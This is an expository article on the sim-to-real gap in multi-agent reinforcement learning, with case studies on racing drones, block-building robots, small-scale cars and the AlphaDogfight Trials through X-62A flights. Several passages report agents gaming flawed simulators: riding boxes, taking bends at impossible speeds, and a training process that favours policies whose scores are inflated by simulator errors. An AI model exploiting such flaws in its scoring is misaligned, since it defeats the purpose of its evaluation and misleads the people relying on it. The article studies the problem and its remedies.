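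*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), calls the absolute value of this difference the performance gap. It uses "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap, because the simulator may be wrong about a surface that the robot never touches, or the policy may be cautious enough to tolerate the error.

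A small gap doesn't show that a policy is good, since a drone that crashes on every lap in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) avoids this problem by comparing the policy's real performance with the best any policy could achieve in reality. This test is stricter, but for most real machines nobody knows the best achievable score.

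### Where the gap comes from

A simulator models a machine and its surroundings with equations. Some of its errors are wrong numbers, such as the weight of a drone or the grip of a tyre. Others are missing effects. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that most robot simulators treat parts as perfectly rigid, although real frames bend and vibrate. Simulators also rarely include the battery. Its voltage drops under heavy load, so a real motor delivers less force just when a racing policy commands the most. Some of the remedies below work for wrong numbers but not for missing effects.

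Sensing and delay are another source of error. A simulator can give the policy its exact position, but a real drone has to estimate its position from cameras and motion sensors, and the estimate arrives late. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that reached 28 metres per second. In tests of its software, the team assumed that camera images arrive 17 milliseconds late. At top speed, the drone travels almost half a metre in that time, and the gates it flies through are only 1.5 metres wide. A constant delay is fairly easy to correct, but a varying one is much harder. The Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition* reports that the team found the sensor delays on the drone supplied to them varied too much.

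Other agents can also behave differently in reality than in simulation. Simulated people usually follow simple patterns, and a policy can come to depend on those patterns. Even when copies of one policy control every machine, the copies behave differently once they run on real hardware. If one car's motor responds late, the cars around it face situations that never came up in training, and their own late responses create more such situations.

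### Why training widens the gap

Suppose a team uses a simulator to choose among 1,000 policies that are all equally good in reality. The simulator's scores are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error. Because the team picks the policy with the highest score, it picks the one with the largest error in its favor. That policy's score is too high by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error, on average. The average excess is about 1.5 standard deviations with ten policies and 4.9 with a million.

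In this example, the policies are equally good, so the team's only loss is an accurate forecast of how its chosen policy will perform. When the policies differ, the team can also choose a worse one. If one policy is really two standard deviations better than the other 999, it gets the top score only about 12% of the time. The rest of the time, the team picks an ordinary policy whose score was raised by chance error.

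Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias. In simplified form, their result is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\theta)\big]$$

where θ stands for the policy's weights and *Ĵ* is its score in an imperfect simulator whose errors average out to zero. The left side is the score that a team can expect to see for the policy it selects. The right side is the true score of the best policy there is. The inequality means that the selected policy will, on average, look at least as good as the best possible one, whether or not it is.

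The figure of 3.2 isn't a forecast for any real project, because training doesn't choose among independent policies, and similar policies have similar errors. However, a learning algorithm searches far more efficiently than someone picking from a list. Each update moves the policy towards whatever scored well, including behaviour that scored well only because of a flaw. The hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes and the early Tartu cars that took bends at impossible speeds learned this way.

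Self-play probably adds to the pressure on agents to exploit errors in the simulator. If one simulated racer gains speed from an error in the simulated aerodynamics, its opponent will keep losing until it exploits the same error. An agent training alone might have settled for a slower but more realistic way of flying.

### Remedies and their limits

#### Measuring the real system

The most direct remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Engineers record how the real machine responds to commands and adjust the simulator's parameters until it responds the same way. Bahnam and colleagues fitted most of their drone's thrust and drag figures to recordings of fast flights. They measured how spinning about one axis affects the others by removing the propellers, throwing the drone into the air with a spin and reading its motion sensor as it fell.

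The team also had to repeat some measurements because the drone's camera sat on a flexible mount that could shift in a crash or repair. After each one, they flew a lap with one of their safer policies. A program then searched for the camera angles that best aligned the gates' expected positions with the gates in the recorded images. In one test on real flight data, every angle started two degrees off. After 40 attempts, the overlap between expected and observed gates had risen from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match.

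Fitting a simulator to measurements of a real machine doesn't add effects that the simulator's equations leave out, and the measurements describe the machine only as it was when they were taken. Even with a fitted model, the forces on the drone during its fastest lap differed substantially from those predicted, sometimes by more than 30%.

*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) identifies another problem. Engineers fit a simulator to predict the world accurately, but training uses it to find the policy with the highest score. A drone model could be accurate for ordinary flight but poor at the extreme speeds at which a racing policy usually flies. The paper proposes adjusting the simulator towards the settings that produce the best real performance after training. This requires real-world tests, which simulation is meant to reduce.

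#### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's physics, sensing or layout during training so that the policy tolerates differences. At the start of each training run through the task, the simulator draws new values for properties such as weight and drag. The policy usually can't observe these values, so it has to find behaviour that works across the whole range. Training then maximises

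$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

where ξ is the set of physical properties and the average is over all the values that the simulator might draw.

Suppose a car has to choose a speed for a bend. Its reward is its speed in metres per second, or zero if it leaves the road. The engineers' best estimate of the highest safe speed is 20. The table shows what the car learns when the simulator varies that limit evenly over different ranges:

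| Variation in training | Highest safe speed | Speed the car learns | Share of training runs that end off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Up to 20% | 16 to 24 | 16 | 0% |
| Up to 50% | 10 to 30 | 15 | 25% |

If the real limit turns out to be 19, the car trained without variation leaves the road every time, and the other two get round safely but more slowly than they could. The last row also shows that domain randomisation doesn't guarantee safety even within its own range. Training settles on 15 metres per second, although the car crashes in a quarter of the training runs at that speed, because the higher speed in the other runs more than makes up for the crashes. Muratore and colleagues note that robust control, an older engineering approach, prepares for the worst case instead. It would choose a speed of 10.

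Randomisation also reduces the selection error described above. If the errors varied independently between versions of the simulator, scoring each policy on 25 versions would make the error five times smaller. The best-scoring of the 1,000 policies would then look about 0.65 standard deviations too good instead of 3.2. Averaging would not reduce an error that every version shares. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks on average as the number of versions grows, and they use an estimate of it to decide when to stop training. Their policies balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart on real machines, without any training on those machines.

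Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, make a similar point about their own failed transfers. A simulator can randomise only the properties it includes, so if it doesn't model the battery, varying other properties won't prepare the policy for a falling voltage. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, add that randomisation becomes harder to use as the number of agents grows, because engineers must also vary how the agents relate to one another. With too much variation, a policy may become so cautious that it can't do the task.

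#### Adding noise and delay

Adding noise and delay randomises what the policy observes and does. The simulator calculates the true state of the scene, adds a random error to each sensor reading, gives the policy a slightly old reading and carries out the policy's commands late. According to Muratore and colleagues, early robotics work used a very simple simulator with this kind of noise to keep the learner from relying on small details that might be wrong.

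Simulated noise is usually independent from one moment to the next, whereas real errors often persist. Suppose each position reading is off by about 10 centimetres. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 readings is off by only about 1 centimetre. But a slightly misaligned camera may shift all 100 readings by the same 10 centimetres, and averaging does not help. A policy trained only with independent noise may learn to trust a run of readings that agree.

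Bahnam and colleagues faced errors that lasted much longer. On ten recorded flights, electrical interference damaged between 8% and 75% of the camera images. On the flight with the most damaged images, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next. Sharp turns also pushed the motion sensor past its limit, and its readings could then be wildly wrong. The team handled this in the drone's software, not in training. When the sensor's readings differed too much from the physics model's predictions, the software used the predictions instead. With the policy that won the competition's main time trial, the drone finished two of four flights before this change and all three after it.

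#### Adapting after deployment

A policy can also adjust while running. One method, rapid motor adaptation, trains a network to estimate from a machine's recent movements how its surroundings are affecting it. For instance, if a car has been moving less than commanded, the policy can compensate.

Adaptation always happens after the disturbance, so it may come too late to prevent a collision. Liu and colleagues tested domain randomisation and rapid motor adaptation on two real ground vehicles that had to reach their goals without hitting anything, with ten trials of each method on each of four tasks. A full step forward was 20 centimetres in simulation, but the real vehicles moved an average of 13.4 centimetres with randomisation and 14.0 with adaptation. Averaged over the tasks, collisions and timeouts ended 65% of trials with randomisation and 47.5% with adaptation.

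Their own method, IDEA, uses a controller that measures each movement and corrects it until it matches the simulated one. The same step came to 19.4 centimetres, and only 10% of trials failed, all through timeouts. The vehicles also wait for each other so their actions start together, as in the simulator. The approach makes them slower and limits them to a few standard movements in a fixed layout. These limits are acceptable for vehicles sharing a maze, but not for racing drones, which can't stop to wait for an opponent.

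None of these remedies deals directly with an opponent or partner who behaves in an unfamiliar way. Engineers can weigh a drone and measure its drag, but they can't list in advance every way another pilot might fly.

### Two drones trained by racing each other

Training against an opponent might help a policy transfer to the real world, because the opponent keeps creating situations that the policy would not meet alone. The most direct evidence comes from *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, in which Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of simulated drones to race and then flew the policies on real 32-gram drones. The two drones in a pair had separate networks that learned at the same time, so the method is closely related to self-play, but the policies did not train against copies of themselves.

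A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead and 5 for passing one while behind. Completing a lap in the lead earns another 50. The drone loses 2 points if it crashes out of the race, 0.1 for lesser contact, and a small amount for commanding fast rotations. Each lap of either track has six gate passes, so before penalties, a drone earns 110 points per lap if it leads all the way and 30 if it trails throughout. The reward does not depend directly on speed, overtaking or blocking.

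Most earlier work on drone racing used a dense reward, which arrives at every step and equals the distance the drone has just gained towards the next gate. The reward for gates and laps is sparse, because it arrives only at certain events. Pasumarti and colleagues compared four training conditions:

| Condition | Opponent in training | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dense single-agent | No | Progress towards the next gate |
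| Sparse single-agent | No | Passing gates and completing laps |
| Dense multi-agent | Yes | Progress, plus gaining ground on the opponent |
| Sparse multi-agent (their method) | Yes | Passing gates and completing laps, with more for leading |

The dense reward worked best for a drone flying alone on a clear track. The dense single-agent policy finished all its simulated runs on a figure-of-eight track and 98% on a more complex one, and it flew faster laps than the sparse single-agent policy. It finished no runs on tracks with obstacles. The obstacles forced the drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it, which loses points under a progress reward. The drone would regain those points as it approached the gate, but training apparently never produced a policy that took the detour.

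#### Results in simulation

The sparse multi-agent policy won an average of 91.17% of its simulated races against the other three policies. Each pairing raced 50 times on each track. On clear tracks, the sparse multi-agent policy beat the dense single-agent policy in all 50 races on the figure of eight and in 42 of 50 on the complex track.

The average slightly overstates the method's racing ability because it includes the tracks with obstacles, where both dense policies failed and a drone could win just by finishing the course. The results were closest on the figure-of-eight track without obstacles, where the policy won 62% of races against the sparse single-agent policy and 66% against the dense multi-agent one. Pasumarti and colleagues say the losses and draws often happened because the opponent flew into their drone or behaved erratically, in ways their policy had not encountered in training.

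The policy also reacted to the state of the race. On the complex track, it averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent but slowed to 5.3 once the opponent had crashed. With no opponent left to take the lead, flying fast only added risk. In one real race, a drone with a narrow lead took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

#### Results with real drones

On the real figure of eight, average speed differed from simulated speed by 0.76 metres per second for the dense single-agent policy and 0.43 for the sparse multi-agent policy. The multi-agent policy also had fewer real crashes and collisions, although neither policy had any in simulation. Both policies used the same simulator, randomisation and type of drone.

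Pasumarti and colleagues think that the opponent may act as a kind of adversarial domain randomisation, varying the training conditions in ways that are especially hard for the policy. They did not test this explanation, and their comparison can't settle it, because the two policies differ in both their rewards and whether they had an opponent. The dense multi-agent policy also trained against an opponent but transferred badly, so competition alone was not enough, and the sparse reward may explain much of the better transfer. Measuring the speed gap for the sparse single-agent policy would help to separate the effect of the reward from that of the opponent.

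Each pairing also raced only three times on each track in the real world. A drone exactly as good as its opponent would still win all three races one time in eight. On the complex track, the sparse multi-agent policy won two races against the dense single-agent policy, and the third was a draw because both drones crashed.

A motion-capture system of 25 cameras tracked the drones and gave each policy the positions of its own drone and its opponent's about 100 times a second, which removed most of the sensing problem. The experiment therefore tests transfer to real motors, real air and a real opponent, but not to a drone that has to find its opponent with its own camera.

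#### The weak opponent

The dense multi-agent policy flew poorly on real drones and consistently lost to its other opponents, but it drew all three races against the sparse multi-agent policy on the figure of eight. The sparse policy's drone crashed in all three, twice when it already had a clear lead and once at the start, as both drones rushed for the central gate.

A drone with a clear lead can crash because of its opponent even if the two never touch. The network's 42 inputs include the opponent's position and velocity, which affect its commands whether or not a collision is likely. In training, the opponent was always a capable racer or one that had failed in the ways capable racers fail. An opponent whose policy transferred badly probably produced combinations of position and speed that the network had never received and had not learned to respond to sensibly. Pasumarti and colleagues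 likewise blame behaviour outside the range their policy had trained on.

The sparse multi-agent policy beat the dense single-agent policy in their direct races, but because of these draws the two had the same average win rate on the track. One drone's sim-to-real gap had become a problem for the other, so a team could measure its own drone perfectly and still not know how it would fly against another team's drone.

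### Craft robots and changed starting states

Zhao and colleagues studied timing, another multi-agent problem, with wheeled robots that carry blocks and folding ramps to build structures. In one task, the robots cooperate to build the letters TPX. In the other, two teams each try to build a two-storey structure when there is enough material for only one. The competing teams trained by a form of self-play in which only one team learned at a time. When that team reached a set success rate, the researchers froze its policy and trained the other. The robots learned to block the other team's building site and to take a block from its structure.

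In the training simulator, all the robots start and finish each step together. Real robots take different amounts of time, since turning is slower than continuing straight. After one step, some robots have finished while others are still moving, an arrangement the training simulator could never produce.

To remedy this, the researchers ran the trained robots in a second, slower simulator with realistic timing and recorded what happened. They picked five moments from each of three recordings, then trained the policy again in the first simulator with these 15 situations as starting points. The robots thus practised continuing from the kinds of disordered situations that bad timing creates.

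| Training method | Letters, training simulator | Letters, realistic simulator | Contest, training simulator | Contest, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9% | 46.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| Randomisation | 90.0% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| New starting states | 98.5% | 66.7% | 75.7% | 53.3% |
| Both | 99.4% | 76.7% | 72.1% | 66.7% |

In the contest, a game counts as a success if either team wins. Randomisation here meant replacing 30% of the robots' actions with a stop, to imitate failed actions.

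Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a 20% improvement in sim-to-real performance. The gain was 20 percentage points on the letters task and 10 in the contest, but both were measured in the second simulator, which the researchers used as a stand-in for reality. Each result there is based on 30 attempts, so the gain on the letters task amounts to six more successes. The researchers also ran the policies on real robots and saw the same blocking behaviour, but they give no success rates for those runs.

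The idea is still useful for self-play because it adds situations that copies of an agent with perfect timing would never create for each other. It might have helped the racing drones if someone had recorded flights against the opponent that transferred badly and started training from moments in those flights. But the method covers only the kinds of problems that someone has already recorded.

### Collisions in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab

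Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, measured transfer to real machines. Their laboratory has a miniature road network with cars at 1:18 scale. They trained policies in a simple simulator with four cars at an intersection, all using the same neural network. They then tested the policies, with no further training, on the whole map in the same simulator, in a "digital twin" (a more detailed simulator fitted to recordings of the real cars) and in the laboratory. Each setting had 27 runs of 18 seconds with three cars.

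| Setting | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Metres outside the lane per 100 m | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 0.37 | 46.0 | 0.759 |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 38.8 | 0.771 |
| Real cars | 4.49 | 41.1 | 0.728 |

The three cars together cover about 40 metres in a run, so these rates amount to roughly one collision every seven runs in the training simulator and nearly two per run in the laboratory.

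Only part of this twelvefold increase is due to the real world. In the training simulator, the policy's commands move the cars directly. In the other two settings, a separate controller turns the commands into a smooth path and follows it. This controller probably explains why the real cars kept to their lanes slightly better than the simulated ones. The fairest comparison is between the digital twin and the laboratory, which use the same controller, and collisions roughly doubled from the first to the second. Results varied widely between runs. Without the highest and lowest quarters of results, the rise is from 1.47 to 2.45.

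The benchmark probably understates the difficulty of adding more agents. Beerwerth and colleagues first tried larger groups, such as five cars, but these collided so often that people had to keep resetting them. The cars also had help that ordinary traffic lacks, since an overhead camera located every car and each policy received its neighbours' positions. The same policy drove all the cars, so the extra collisions occurred even without unfamiliar drivers.

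### MonoRace: successful transfer without self-play

The drone described by Bahnam and colleagues shows how well transfer can work when other agents hardly matter. According to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, the team, from Delft University of Technology, entered it in a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and published the work in the journal *Science Robotics* on 14 October 2026. The drone won the time trial for AI teams and then beat three human world champions in a knockout contest. Its fastest time for two laps of an 11-gate course was 16.56 seconds. It carried a single camera and used no motion capture.

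The policy trained alone in simulation. It was rewarded mainly for making progress and passing gates, and penalised for crashing or looking away from the next gate. The team used a fitted physics model and varied most of its properties by 30% to 50%. They trained several policies, from a cautious one that took about 23 seconds to the one that took 16 seconds and beat the champions. The cautious policy completed 88.4% of its 43 real flights. It had trained with more variation than the fastest policy, but its rewards were also different, so the results don't show how much of its reliability came from randomisation.

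The policies' real lap times closely matched the simulated averages, but their crash rates clearly differed because the simulator left out the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. A team that checked only lap times would have overestimated the simulator's accuracy.

The wins over human pilots are a less clear comparison of speed. The organisers' results list no finishing time for the human pilot in any of the three heats, which suggests that the pilots did not finish, and no time for either side in the final. Even so, the drone stayed on the course at up to 100 kilometres an hour while champions apparently failed to complete it, so its training transferred well.

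The Delft team trained its MonoRace policy without an opponent, so the result is not evidence for or against self-play. With single-agent training and a carefully fitted model, the team achieved close agreement between lap times in simulation and in real flight. The larger speed gap that Pasumarti and colleagues found for their single-agent policy is therefore not an unavoidable result of training without an opponent. They had deliberately avoided measuring their drones in detail.

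The competition also included a race between four AI drones. The Delft drone took off first and was more than twice as fast as the slowest of the others, so it soon had to lap them. It could not detect other drones, flew into one and finished third.

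## Air combat: from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

The Delft drone could win a time trial without detecting other drones, but a pilot in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, has to respond constantly to the opponent. Dogfighting is also an unusually complete case, because an agent developed directly from the winner of a simulated contest in 2020 flew a full-sized jet in 2024.

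### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to prepare for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to test AI pilots in real aircraft. Eight teams each trained an agent to fly a simulated F-16 fighter against one other F-16. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, and DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who worked there, describe the contest from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*.

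APL also supplied practice opponents and trained the best of them by self-play. The newest agent fought stored copies of itself, meeting the stronger ones more often. Once it won a set share of its fights, APL added a copy of it to the pool of opponents and made the task harder.

In the final in August 2020, an agent called Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. Falco came from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. Falco then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course, known only by the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won all five fights, which took about ten minutes in total.

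### Falco's training

Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that Heron switched to proximal policy optimisation, the same method as the Generals.io agent, after another algorithm stopped improving. He said the reward depended mainly on the distance to the opponent and on the track angle, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the direction to the opponent.

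Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, said the agents in the league had different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft.

Aviation Week also says that Falco learned from at least 4 billion examples, and describes them as dogfights, which can't be right. Darcey says they were time steps, which he thought lasted a tenth of a second each, and that the finished agent had 31 years of flight experience. That is just under a billion seconds, so a billion dogfights would have lasted less than a second each. At the contest's limit of five minutes per fight, 31 years is about 3.3 million full-length fights. (Darcey's figures don't quite agree either, since 4 billion tenths of a second is only about 13 years.)

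Darcey compares the league to AlphaStar's, in which agents fought past copies of themselves as well as exploiters. Neither he nor Bell says how many of Falco's opponents were its own copies. Their accounts show that Falco trained in a league whose members learned to beat one another, which is closely related to self-play, but they don't show that it trained mostly against itself.

### How the head-on attack arose

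Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent and stay there. Falco instead attacked from the front, pointing its nose at the opponent as the two aircraft approached each other. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered a rival agent, describes this tactic as difficult and says fighter pilots don't typically use it.

Heron did not program the tactic. Darcey thinks it emerged because the agents in the league had all become good at conventional manoeuvres, so none could easily get a steady shot at another and many fights ended in draws. Agents that attacked at the first pass won more often, and Heron kept the winners. If he is right, the tactic came from an autocurriculum, much as the seekers' use of ramps did in hide-and-seek.

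The reward probably contributed too, because rewarding an agent for pointing at its opponent favours a shot from the front as much as one from behind. Lockheed's second-place agent is some evidence for this, because its designers trained separate policies with and without a reward for getting behind the opponent.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the Lockheed agent, PHANG-MAN, which combined three policies. One learned to take a position behind the opponent that was hard to escape. The other two were "shooters", one aggressive and one conservative. Their reward did not depend on which side they attacked from, and both learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. A fourth network chose between the three policies ten times a second. The combined agent won 65 of 100 fights against the aggressive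 shooter alone and lost 16.

PHANG-MAN trained through self-play and against 30 other opponents. It started against simple scripted aircraft. Once it was winning more than half its fights, Lockheed added earlier versions of the agent, its component policies and imitations of other teams' agents. Lockheed also asked a former pilot and an Air Force officer to watch recordings, and adjusted the rewards in response. As a result, human advice influenced PHANG-MAN's tactics more than it influenced Falco's.

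PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the F-16 instructor course 5–0, partly with aggressive shots from the front and side. Two agents trained with different algorithms, rewards and opponents used similar tactics and got the same score against a human expert. This suggests that the contest's conditions, and not only Heron's training method, strongly favoured the agents.

### Which advantages would survive in a real fight

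#### A cone instead of a gun

The simulated aircraft did not fire bullets. An F-16 damaged its opponent whenever its nose pointed within one degree of it from 500 to 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres). Pope and colleagues give the damage per second at a distance of *d* feet as

$$D(d)=\frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

Suppose that an aircraft keeps its nose on an approaching opponent from 3,000 feet until it turns away at a distance of *s* feet, and that the two close at a constant *v* feet per second. Adding up the damage along the way gives

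$$\int_s^{3000}\frac{3000-x}{2500}\,\frac{dx}{v}=\frac{(3000-s)^2}{5000\,v}$$

At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, the results are:

| Distance at which the attacker turns away | Damage done | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 0.11 | 16% |
| 1,000 feet | 0.45 | 64% |
| 500 feet | 0.71 | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes in the last 1,500 feet, which take less than a second to cover. An agent trained on this reward will therefore tend to hold its aim as long as it can.

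In a real fight, ammunition is limited and shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim at where the opponent will be. Heron's agents didn't even have to learn when to fire. Bell says the cone removed the need to learn this, and that training data for it would have been very sparse. Head-on gunshots are possible in reality, but Falco's advantage in them would not carry over without new training.

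#### Perfect knowledge

The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. A real aircraft has to estimate its opponent's position with radar or cameras while the opponent tries to make this difficult. At 3,000 feet, one degree to either side is about 52 feet, so a sensor error of 60 feet could make Falco miss completely. Darcey accepts that perfect information gave Falco a great advantage, and says the aim was to show that people should take the technology seriously.

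#### Precise control

Falco's fine control is more likely to carry over to a real aircraft, because a computer can make small, quick corrections there too. Bell credits the smoothness of Falco's control more than its speed. Falco issued commands about ten times a second, while many competitors seemed to issue 50. In the fights against Lockheed, the two aircraft often pointed at each other and both did damage, and Falco gained its lead in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's aim was off.

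However, precision in a simulator can depend on tiny details. When Pope and colleagues ran the same network on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about one part in a million. These differences, repeated 50 times a second, sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by rounding the numbers during training. On a real aircraft, gusts and worn control surfaces would cause far larger differences.

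#### Ignoring the safety rules

In training, US pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take a gunshot at an angle of more than 135 degrees, which rules out head-on shots. The contest enforced neither rule, and both Falco and Banger often broke them. But Banger had spent years forming habits based on those rules, and he said he might be uncomfortable putting his aircraft where it could hit something.

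Pope and colleagues list only two ways for an aircraft to lose, running out of health and going below the minimum altitude, and do not mention collision. An agent whose nose is within one degree of an opponent 500 feet away is aimed less than 9 feet from the opponent's centre. At the closing speed used above, the two could collide in under 0.3 seconds, and the contest's scoring did not discourage that risk.

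The training rules would not apply in a war, so Falco could keep its advantage over a pilot with cautious habits. The risk of a collision would remain, but a commander might accept it for an uncrewed aircraft. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot at an enemy.

#### No strain on the body

Hard turns press pilots into their seats with several times their own weight. This strain can't explain Banger's loss to Falco, because Banger was sitting in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and didn't feel it. In real aircraft, the strain would affect only the human pilot, so an uncrewed opponent would have a larger advantage than Falco did. The agent loses some of that advantage if its aircraft has people on board, as every X-62A flight described below did.

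### The last round

The contest rules did not allow agents to learn between fights, but Banger could. In the fifth fight, he stopped using conventional F-16 tactics against Falco's attacks. DeMay and colleagues say he manoeuvred sharply out of the plane of the turn and survived the early passes. He then took the fight down towards the "hard deck", the altitude below which an aircraft would lose. Pope and colleagues put it at 1,000 feet.

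Banger had a good reason to try this trap. Bell says that in earlier trials, Heron's agents had flown below the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations. But Heron had concentrated on fixing this weakness before the final, and Falco stayed above the limit and won.

According to Darcey, if an opponent avoided the head-on pass, Falco could turn with the other aircraft, get behind it and shoot in the ordinary way, so Banger did not have an easy fight even after surviving the first attack. Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* reports that Falco later lost to a video-game player.

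### The first flights on the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and accept commands from AI agents. DARPA had planned to test the agents on small drones first but skipped that step. TWZ reports that Heron, on its own, had flown its technology on drones more than 70 times by 2021, when Shield AI bought the company.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 AI flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and a programme for longer-range combat. The opponents were simulated, so the agents could fight them without risking a collision.

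EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL supplied ACE agents. Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, says in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team had no major issues but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not publish the size of these differences, so outsiders cannot calculate the sim-to-real gap.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that, during early flights, pilots found that the simulation-trained agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers added this as a constraint in training, and the company says that precision and safety improved immediately.

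### Keeping the aircraft and its pilots safe

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Hefron says that agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but without rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The team added those rules before live flight. The wins in those early simulations are therefore a poor forecast of how the agents would do in reality, because the agents could make turns that a real aircraft must avoid.

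Other limits protected the people nearby. Software on the X-62A limited how it could fly and helped it avoid the ground and other aircraft. Shield AI says that the test team would stop an engagement if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. That minimum altitude was ten times as high as in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which left far more room to recover from a mistake. Before live flight, Shield AI also expected its agents to win more than 90% of the simulated fights they began with an advantage, and to be destroyed in fewer than 10% of those they began at a disadvantage.

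Safety pilots sat in the aircraft and could disconnect the agent. According to Hefron, they did not have to take over during the 21 missions before the dogfights. This is encouraging but does not establish a low failure rate. If the pilots had needed to intervene on an average of one flight in ten, there would still have been about an 11% chance of 21 flights without an intervention. AFRL also says that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights did not repeatedly test one finished agent.

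Researchers later tested another kind of protection, called *Guardrails*, with a person at the controls. The system, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), uses control barrier functions, a mathematical method for adjusting commands that would take a system outside chosen limits. In September 2024, it completed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. These tests are evidence that the software works, but they did not show how it would interact with an agent trained to win dogfights.

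### The 2023 dogfights

In September 2023, the X-62A flew under AI control against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finally had the aircraft approach nose to nose. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air.

Accounts of the speed differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the aircraft often came within 2,000 feet of each other while flying at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. But Maryann Karlen of the Air Force Test Pilot School gives the speed as 1,200 miles per hour in a DARPA video quoted by TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, and AFRL repeats that figure. Mach 2 is at least 1,300 miles per hour at the altitudes where an F-16 flies, so the magazine's figure is probably wrong.

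Even 1,200 miles per hour may be the two aircraft's closing speed, not the speed of either one. Two aircraft each flying at 600 miles per hour towards the other would close at that speed. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports just over 550 miles per hour for a later X-62A flight, which fits this reading.

By the AlphaDogfight formula, an attacker that turned away at 2,000 feet would do only 16% of the damage possible in a full head-on pass. According to the DARPA video, the agents also never broke the training rules. If those rules included the 135-degree limit on gunshots, the agents can't have used Falco's favourite attack. The real dogfights therefore tested more restrained tactics than the one that beat Banger.

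In Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, officials say that the agents "performed well in general" but withhold their win-loss ratio for national security reasons. Hefron argued that asking who won would miss much of what the team had tested. The public evidence supports the claim that an AI agent flew close to a crewed fighter without the safety pilot having to disconnect it, but not the claim that the agent fought better than a person. TWZ quotes Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, as saying that the company's AI fighter pilot wins 99.9% of engagements, but he doesn't say against whom or whether they took place in the air.

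#### From Falco to the Air Force secretary's flight

On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat of the X-62A, with a safety pilot behind him, while a Shield AI agent flew the aircraft against an F-16. Kendall pressed a button to hand over control in about a dozen situations. *Inside the AI-Enabled Pilot that Flew Air Force Secretary Kendall* (Easley, 2024) reports that the agent was developed directly from the Heron agent that won AlphaDogfight. Shield AI had split it into modules so that engineers could rearrange them for other tasks.

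Shield AI says it trained its X-62A agents by reinforcement learning in an "evolving opponent league", with millions of simulated dogfights a day and experienced pilots helping to set the objectives. As with Falco, it is clear that the agents trained against other agents, but not how many of those were copies. DARPA and the Air Force have not said which organisation's agents flew each of the 2023 dogfights, so the agents in those dogfights may not all have trained this way.

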